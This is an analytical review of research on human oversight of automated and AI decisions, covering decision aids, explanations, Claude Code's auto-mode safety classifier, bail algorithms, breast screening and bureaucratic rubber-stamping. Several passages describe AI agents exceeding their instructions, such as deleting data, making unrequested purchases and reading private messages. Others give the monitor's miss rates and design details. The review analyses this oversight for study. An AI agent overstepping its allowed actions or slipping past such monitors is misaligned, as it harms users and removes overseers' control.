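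Trials with people have had fairly good results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with tasks such as labelling photographs and identifying emotions in text. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw sets of a fixed size that were equally likely to contain the right answer. A conformal set shrinks when the model is confident, which leaves people fewer options to choose from, and they can treat a larger set as a sign to take more care.

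The benefit of conformal prediction sets depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared them with showing the model's top answer or top few answers. On easy images, the sets were no better and sometimes worse. They helped most on images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small, even though their guarantee doesn't extend to such images.

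A designer must also decide whether people may choose something outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested both versions with 2,751 participants and found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. On accuracy alone, this favors hiding the unlikely drafts. But when the right answer is missing from the set, the restricted version makes a correct decision impossible, even for a worker who could have caught the error. The restriction automates part of the selection, although a person still picks the reply.

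### Two answers instead of one

Xu and colleagues also tested a fixed set of two options, which they call Top-2. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. The researchers tested this on questions where the model had low confidence, because a human check should be most useful there. The comparison below covers 122 such questions.

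| | Without help | With two answers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The model was scored as right or wrong on each question by its most common answer over 20 attempts. With the model's help, people did about as well as the model alone, which was right on 37.7% of these questions. Most of the gain came from people accepting the model's right answers. When the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and those who did were right less often than those who didn't (22.0% versus 28.9%).

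Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the answers made people rely on them too much, but the evidence is not conclusive. The gain on wrong answers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.213), but the confidence interval includes improvements of more than 12 points. A rough comparison of the two gains gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so the difference between them is uncertain too. The people who saw two answers were a separately recruited group of 46, and no group saw only one answer. The experiment therefore compares two explained answers with no help, and can't isolate the effect of adding the second answer.

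There is some evidence that the second answer added little. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If a shop shows two drafts to encourage comparison, its worker may read the top one and only glance at the other.

Xu and colleagues examined individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. A proposed answer to a question about a long story helps the reader know what to look for, and a nearly right answer can be easy to correct. Suggestions did more harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people took the answer as a shortcut. They also misled people on matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funnier. A refund recommendation that cites a line in the order record is more like the question about the story, because the worker can look up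 the line.

### Written reasons

Reasons could help a reviewer find mistakes. If the draft refund comes with the explanation "no earlier refund on this order", a worker who remembers one can see where the model went wrong. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a worker who finds the explanation convincing may stop checking.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people who work with an AI about as accurate as they are. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

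The explanations of 2021 were much cruder than those a language model writes now. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment with GPT-4 in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 real entries to a competition for ideas in global health. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw its recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Screeners who had AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The written reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria but had more influence on subjective criteria, where screeners could look up less.

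Reports of the experiment differ on whether AI recommendations with reasons improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its rejections. Recommendations with and without reasons both improved on unaided screening, but adding reasons increased agreement without improving quality. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes a newer version of the research, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led screeners to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

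Both versions report that reasons gave no advantage over a bare recommendation. The wrongful rejections matter in a first round of screening because later judges never see the good ideas that were rejected, though they can still turn down a weak idea that gets through. The shop has a similar problem if the AI recommends refusing a refund and gives a persuasive reason, since a customer who accepts the refusal may never complain again.

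In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the psychological cause. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their answers. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

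On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times in 12, and corrected a wrong answer with its help 0.6 times. Those who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from right to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause automation bias in this way.

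Only the explanations were randomly assigned, however, and their overall effect was small. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105 (*p* ≈ 0.14), which corresponds to about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person. People who trusted the AI more may have both rated it as more transparent and followed it more, whatever they saw on the screen. The experiment suggests a plausible way explanations might mislead people, but it is weak evidence that these explanations did so.

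Some explanations describe an AI's faults instead of giving reasons for its recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.305).

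The benefit Daish and colleagues reported was in fairness, which they measured partly as the gap between each person's accuracy on Black and white parole candidates. The gap shrank across the three conditions, but so did the gap expected by chance, because people judged more cases in each successive condition. An unbiased person who judges four candidates from each group will often get three right in one group and two in the other. The last column below gives the expected gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

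| Condition | Cases per person | Reported gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 26.7 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19.2 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 13.7 points |

The improvement may come entirely from the different numbers of cases, because the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers would not distort their results.

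The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart, though the number of cases may have affected this result too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if people are right 60% of the time overall, at least 56% of their pooled denials must be correct. The average could be as low as 45% only because the researchers calculated the share for each person first, and some people denied parole to very few of their eight candidates.

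Explanations can also fail because people don't read them. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to skip the explanations, especially when told that they might involve race and gender.

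In a second experiment, the AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had earned a professional certificate during those years. This made an explanation of the rating more valuable, because they could disregard the rating if it was based on the gap. But the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, and it rose only after the researchers explained this reasoning to them. A worker who knows something the model doesn't may likewise fail to see that she could use the model's reasons to judge whether her knowledge matters.

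DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and laypeople, which found that explaining an AI's recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations.

### Effects when the model is right and when it is wrong

The preselection row below is an inference from research on defaults in general, since those studies did not test AI recommendations.

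| Element | When the model is right | When the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High position in the list | People find the right answer more easily, especially if they look quickly or can stop early | Searchers choose weaker results, and examiners' few false matches cluster near the top |
| Preselection | Little change if people would choose the option anyway, and fewer needless rejections | More people keep an option they would not have chosen |
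| Confidence badge | People follow answers with high confidence more readily | A low figure or an expression of doubt leads people to accept fewer errors, but a high figure on a wrong answer misleads them |
| Conformal set | The choice is narrower and still includes the right answer | The set may still contain the right answer, but if it doesn't, people who must choose from it cannot be right |
| Two answers with short explanations | Accuracy rises by 17.4 points (Xu and colleagues) | A gain of 5.3 points, not statistically significant |
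| Written reasons | More acceptance of right advice in the 2021 experiment, but no significant increase in helpful switches in the car-price experiment (Matschak and colleagues) | More acceptance of wrong advice in the 2021 experiment, and more good ideas rejected in the screening experiment (Wright) |

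## Trials that compare human approval with automatic action

In the experiments on labels, badges and reasons, a person decided each case. But a shop considering automatic selection needs trials that compare a person who approves every action with a system that acts by itself or chooses which cases a person sees. Researchers have compared such arrangements in software development, simulated control tasks, breast screening and bail hearings.

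### A model in place of the approval prompt

Claude Code, the agent that the farming analysts used, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before most of these actions, which the user approves or rejects. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the actions, and the agent continues unless the classifier blocks one. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and according to its *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode.

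Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding whether to allow it. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

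The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the check then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, up from 6.6%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be between about 9% and 30%.

To justify the new default, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The company takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if almost all the commands were harmless. Users also have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command that lists the files in a folder.

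Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. Some set limits beforehand or reviewed the finished work instead of watching each step. An approval can therefore reflect fatigue or a plan to check the result later. Checking later is reasonable for a reversible edit, but not for a deleted database.

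By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had already written rules that let practically any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Without the classifier, these users would often have had no review.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The classifier reviewed the same commands.

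The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
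| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 prompts to stop six more commands.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so they were more likely to miss a command if the classifier had missed it too.

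The figure of 943 applies if a person can only add blocks. If she can also overrule the classifier, she may do more harm than good, since the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked. Auto mode guards against this for some actions. For example, it never approves sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is habituation, though the drop may overstate how much any one person's attention declined, because the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

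### How far the Claude Code results carry over

The testers worked in an environment that the researchers had set up, so they would have lost nothing of their own if a folder had been deleted, and they may have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do real damage. A developer working on her employer's database has more reason to read the prompt.

The user also knows what she meant by her request, which the testers didn't. When the classifier missed one of the 52 real cases, it had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge that better than any model. Because the testers worked on somebody else's project, they lacked much of this advantage, so the six extra catches may understate what an attentive owner would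 add.

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed better in it. The study reports catch rates but not false override rates (how often the testers and the classifier rejected harmless commands in those sessions). Still, a difference of 75 percentage points leaves a lot of room for error, and only a very large bias could make 13.6% a good catch rate.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

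Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode would have the higher rate of flagged serious harm across all sessions if its sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 manual sessions would contain about 6.3 flagged cases of serious harm, and 10,000 auto mode sessions about 7.2. Anthropic also reports that adopters of auto mode on team and enterprise plans completed about 25% more code changes, but they may have been busier developers to begin with.

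When the results came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed with the central claim that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through and asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. This limit would help even when both reviewers fail, as they did for 110 of the commands.

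Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in an earlier account it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The headline comparison supports replacing a reviewer like the average tester, but it didn't include a test of careful reviewers.

### Fewer prompts in plain language

In an independent experiment, human review worked much better but still did not reliably stop most of the unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The task required 11 of the 18 actions the agent attempted. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

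One group approved every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and asked the person about the other ten, which were all seven out-of-scope actions and three required ones. The last row below shows the calculated result if the model had blocked everything it flagged.

| Arrangement | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Required actions completed | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
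| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18 |
| Model allows eight, person decides ten | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10 |
| Model blocks all ten | 100% | 72.7% | 0 |

The difference in blocking between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. People in the second group approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions, although the model had flagged every one. They also approved about 89% of the three required actions that the model had flagged unnecessarily, so they were distinguishing good actions from bad. An automatic block would have prevented more overreach, but it would have left more than a quarter of the day's work undone.

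A third group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 39.6% of the out-of-scope actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, so its comparison with the other groups is somewhat less reliable.

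Yan's participants blocked more than half of the bad actions, while Anthropic's testers blocked about one in seven. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in everyday language, and seven of the 18 actions were out of scope. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. However, Yan's out-of-scope actions were less alarming, and some people may have approved a $12 insurance policy because they thought it was a good idea, not because they weren't paying attention.

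### Taking over when the automation fails

The Claude Code and Yan experiments measured whether someone stopped a bad action. A person may also have to take over the work when the system fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with 30 people on a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. They divided the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and compared ways of sharing these functions between person and computer.

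People and computers together performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. A shop that switched from a recommendation label to automatic sending would face the same trade-off. It would normally answer more complaints, but its workers would be out of practice if the system stopped.

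When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, though overall performance improved only slightly. This suggests that automating a step doesn't always make people less aware of what is happening. Perhaps choosing takes attention that they could otherwise spend on watching. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving it to either one. Thirty people on one simulated task can't establish general rules, and none of them was reviewing a language model's output, but the experiment does show that automating selection and automating execution can have different effects.

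If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. The user then has to judge individual commands when something has probably gone wrong and she may not have been following the work. Anthropic's experiment tested people who had been approving prompts all along, so it didn't measure how well people handle the switch from automatic to manual approval.

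### Letting a risk score decide how many radiologists read

The largest trials in real use are in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram and call back women with suspicious findings for further tests. Most mammograms show no cancer, so these scarce experts spend a lot of time reading normal scans.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44% less reading. *Augmentation or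 erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists with AI recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% under double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

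Sensitivity, the number of cancers detected at screening divided by detected plus interval cancers, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, it would have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, and the value of that part depends on how many of those cancers needed treatment. According to the position paper, detecting most of them was a genuine benefit because they were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

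MASAI supports using AI to decide which scans merit a second human reading. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial didn't test clearing women automatically. In AJMC, a managed-care journal, lead author Jessie Gommers makes the similarly limited claim that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

### A "normal" label and a late alert

The German PRAIM study kept both readers and gave them two kinds of advice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled the least suspicious 56.7% of scans "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the scan to be clear. It then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist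 could change her mind or dismiss the alert.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 (interim) | 20 (interim) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Effect of AI on reading | 44% less | | "Normal" scans took less time | |

The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. These diagnoses made up about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts were right, because some of those women may receive a diagnosis later.

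The pattern was reversed when radiologists disagreed with the "normal" label. They recalled 1,905 women whose scans carried the label and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. These recalls saved some women from a missed diagnosis but caused almost 1,900 false alarms.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated a scenario in which nobody read the "normal" scans. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer scans. Compared with ordinary double reading, the recall rate would have been 15% lower and the cancer detection rate 16.7% higher. In the actual study, detection was 17.6% higher. This is a fairly strong argument for automatic clearing, though a programme would have to decide whether far fewer false alarms and much less reading justify missing 20 cancers.

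The label may also have led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 in its 154,891 such scans, instead of 20. This gap is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and the groups were not randomly assigned. But radiologists spent less time on scans with the label (a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a label nor an alert), and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may lower recalls by exploiting automation bias.

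PRAIM's lack of random assignment also affects its main results. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some opened the "normal" scans in it and read the rest elsewhere. Before statistical adjustment, they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 and 38.4 women per 1,000. The adjustment widened the gap in detection and made recalls lower with AI than without. Several checks supported the adjustment, but MASAI's randomised comparison deserves more weight. Some of PRAIM's authors were also from the company that makes the software. The adjusted gain of one cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous.

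Other studies come closer to testing AI without a human reader. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a 2023 Swedish study in which AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, performed as well as two radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 old British mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but had slightly lower specificity. When the system was then used live at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough from the old ones to require a new threshold for what counted as suspicious. Someone would still need to notice such a change if the system acted automatically.

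### Judges who overrule a bail recommendation

Many American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. The software makes a recommendation, and the judge can override it. These overrides are harder to assess than dangerous commands, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang dealt with this by comparing judges who received similar cases more or less at random. Defendants whom lenient judges released provide evidence about those whom strict judges detained. The researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10%, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant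 information it lacked, and were less prone to overreact to striking events.

An average over all judges would hide the minority who use their discretion well. A court could in principle keep overrides for only those judges, but it would need many cases to identify them, and removing the other judges' discretion raises legal questions that a comparison of accuracy can't settle.

Overrides can also follow an unfair pattern. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied Kentucky after a 2011 law made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were more likely to override that default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. This pattern is hard to see in any single hearing, just as each shortlist in the hiring experiment looked defensible.

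A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that showing judges the algorithm's recommendation didn't make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse. The two studies used different courts, tools and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they rule out a general claim that either judges or algorithms make better bail decisions, so a court would have to test its own judges and algorithm.

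### When two do better than the better one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

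A hospital where only doctors can make the decision can expect AI help to improve decisions on average. If the hospital could also let the AI decide alone, it should compare the combination with the AI alone, because on average the combination does worse than the better of the two working alone.

The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced them by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

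The earlier threshold for review also gives the condition for improving on the AI alone. If reviews are free and all errors are equally costly, the share *R* of the AI's errors that the person replaces with a right answer must satisfy

*R* > *aF* / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *F* is her false override rate.

| AI accuracy | Errors she must repair if *F* is 2% | Errors she must repair if *F* is 10% |
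|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 95% | 38% | Impossible |
| 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

A reviewer who rejects one in ten of an AI's right answers can't improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, even if she corrects every error. To beat her own unaided accuracy as well, she has to gain more from adopting the AI's right answers than she loses from adopting its wrong ones. She is more likely to beat both the AI and her unaided accuracy if she has information the AI lacks and uses it mainly where the AI is weak, as the best bail judges seemed to do.

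The average loss of 0.23 calls for some caution. Experimenters learn which party is better from the same noisy results they use for the comparison, so the optimizer's curse applies to the better party's score here too. With 50 measurements for each party and no true difference between them, the better score would be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, which could explain part of the loss but not all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues also drew on experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, and most of the results concerned decisions. For tasks that involve creating something, such as text, the estimated gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant.

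A newer review of clinical AI, *Augmentation or erosion?*, separates image reading from open-ended diagnosis and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software points the doctor to a specific place, so its advice is as easy to check as a refund recommendation that cites a line in the order record.

Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis had the person decide every case after seeing the AI's answer. Dividing the cases between the person and the AI can succeed where advice fails. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier study of old mammograms in which the AI decided the cases where it was confident and radiologists decided the rest. The combination outperformed both radiologists alone and AI alone. The person in this arrangement never receives the cases where the AI is confident, so she can't overturn its correct answers or catch its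 mistakes in them.

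## Records of human review in agencies, policing, medicine and companies

Researchers who run a trial usually know which recommendations are wrong. In ordinary use, reviewers work for years under real quotas, and their employers seldom record the right answer. Outsiders have to infer from other records whether the person with formal authority actually made the decision. Logs can show how often reviewers changed the machine's choice, leaked documents can show how an employer organised the work, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over more records. Occasionally a software fault gives reviewers bad advice, which makes it possible to check whether they noticed.

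### Three categories of unemployed people

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how Polish job centres began in 2014 to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software turned the answers into a score that placed the person in one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, with the least available to people in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the system shut many people out of active help with finding work and left them no right of appeal.

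Clerks had the power to change the profile. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, report that they did so in 0.58% of cases. This figure puts a ceiling on how many errors the clerks can have corrected in this way. Every correction is a change, so

catch rate ≤ share of profiles changed / share of profiles wrong.

The clerks corrected at most 5.8% of the errors if 10% of the profiles were wrong, but could have corrected up to 58% if only 1% were. Without an independent check of the profiles, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. The log doesn't record why clerks left a profile alone. They may have agreed with it, lacked the time to question it, or feared having to defend a change to a supervisor.

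A clerk could also influence the result without overriding it. HIIG explains that the interview questions sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, and the clerk had to choose one even if the person talked about illness, childcare and a closed factory. A clerk who wanted a different profile might have got it by choosing a different answer, and the log would show no override. The 0.58% is therefore good evidence that clerks rarely overruled the software openly, but weaker evidence that they had no say.

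### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend decisions and enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials after a year of freedom of information requests and describes them in *Automating the hostile environment*. The materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the country.

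The materials confirm that officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one. Officials also have less time to change their minds after accepting a recommendation, such as one for deportation, than after rejecting it.

The Home Office may have a good reason to ask for written explanations, since they could help its staff find faults in the tool. But the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that the extra step will also make officials accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. The Home Office could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whatever the official decided.

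Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations. The training materials describe the screen but not what officials do with it, so they don't show whether anything would. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the Home Office calls the tool rules-based and says that a human remains responsible for each decision. That responsibility may not prevent rubber-stamping, since the Polish clerks were responsible too. Figures on how often officials reject recommendations, and an audit of those they accept, would be more informative. Outsiders are unlikely to get many details, since the ICO, the British information regulator, ruled that the Home Office could keep parts of the material secret to protect immigration controls.

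### Denials signed in batches

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records from the American health insurer Cigna that show how long its reviewers spent on claims flagged by a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is on Cigna's list of those for which it considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who signs the denial.

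According to the records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Several former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files.

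Cigna replied that the reporting had misrepresented a simple process. It said it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have received them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code or appeal, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service. Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims that don't match, and that the sorting involves no algorithms or AI. In its response to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

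The 94% figure describes how the software sorts claims, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors handled the 300,000 denials they signed. If it applied to the same two months, those denials would be 6% of about 5 million claims, and no doctor would have seen the other 4.7 million. Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly matters here, since a simple table can settle a case as completely as a language model can.

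An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine most cases individually, but not that most denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led PxDx's design, said that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the list of diagnoses is good, a doctor who spends ten minutes on each mismatch may add very little. In that case, scrutiny should go to the list, and a doctor's signature on each letter gives patients a false impression of who decided.

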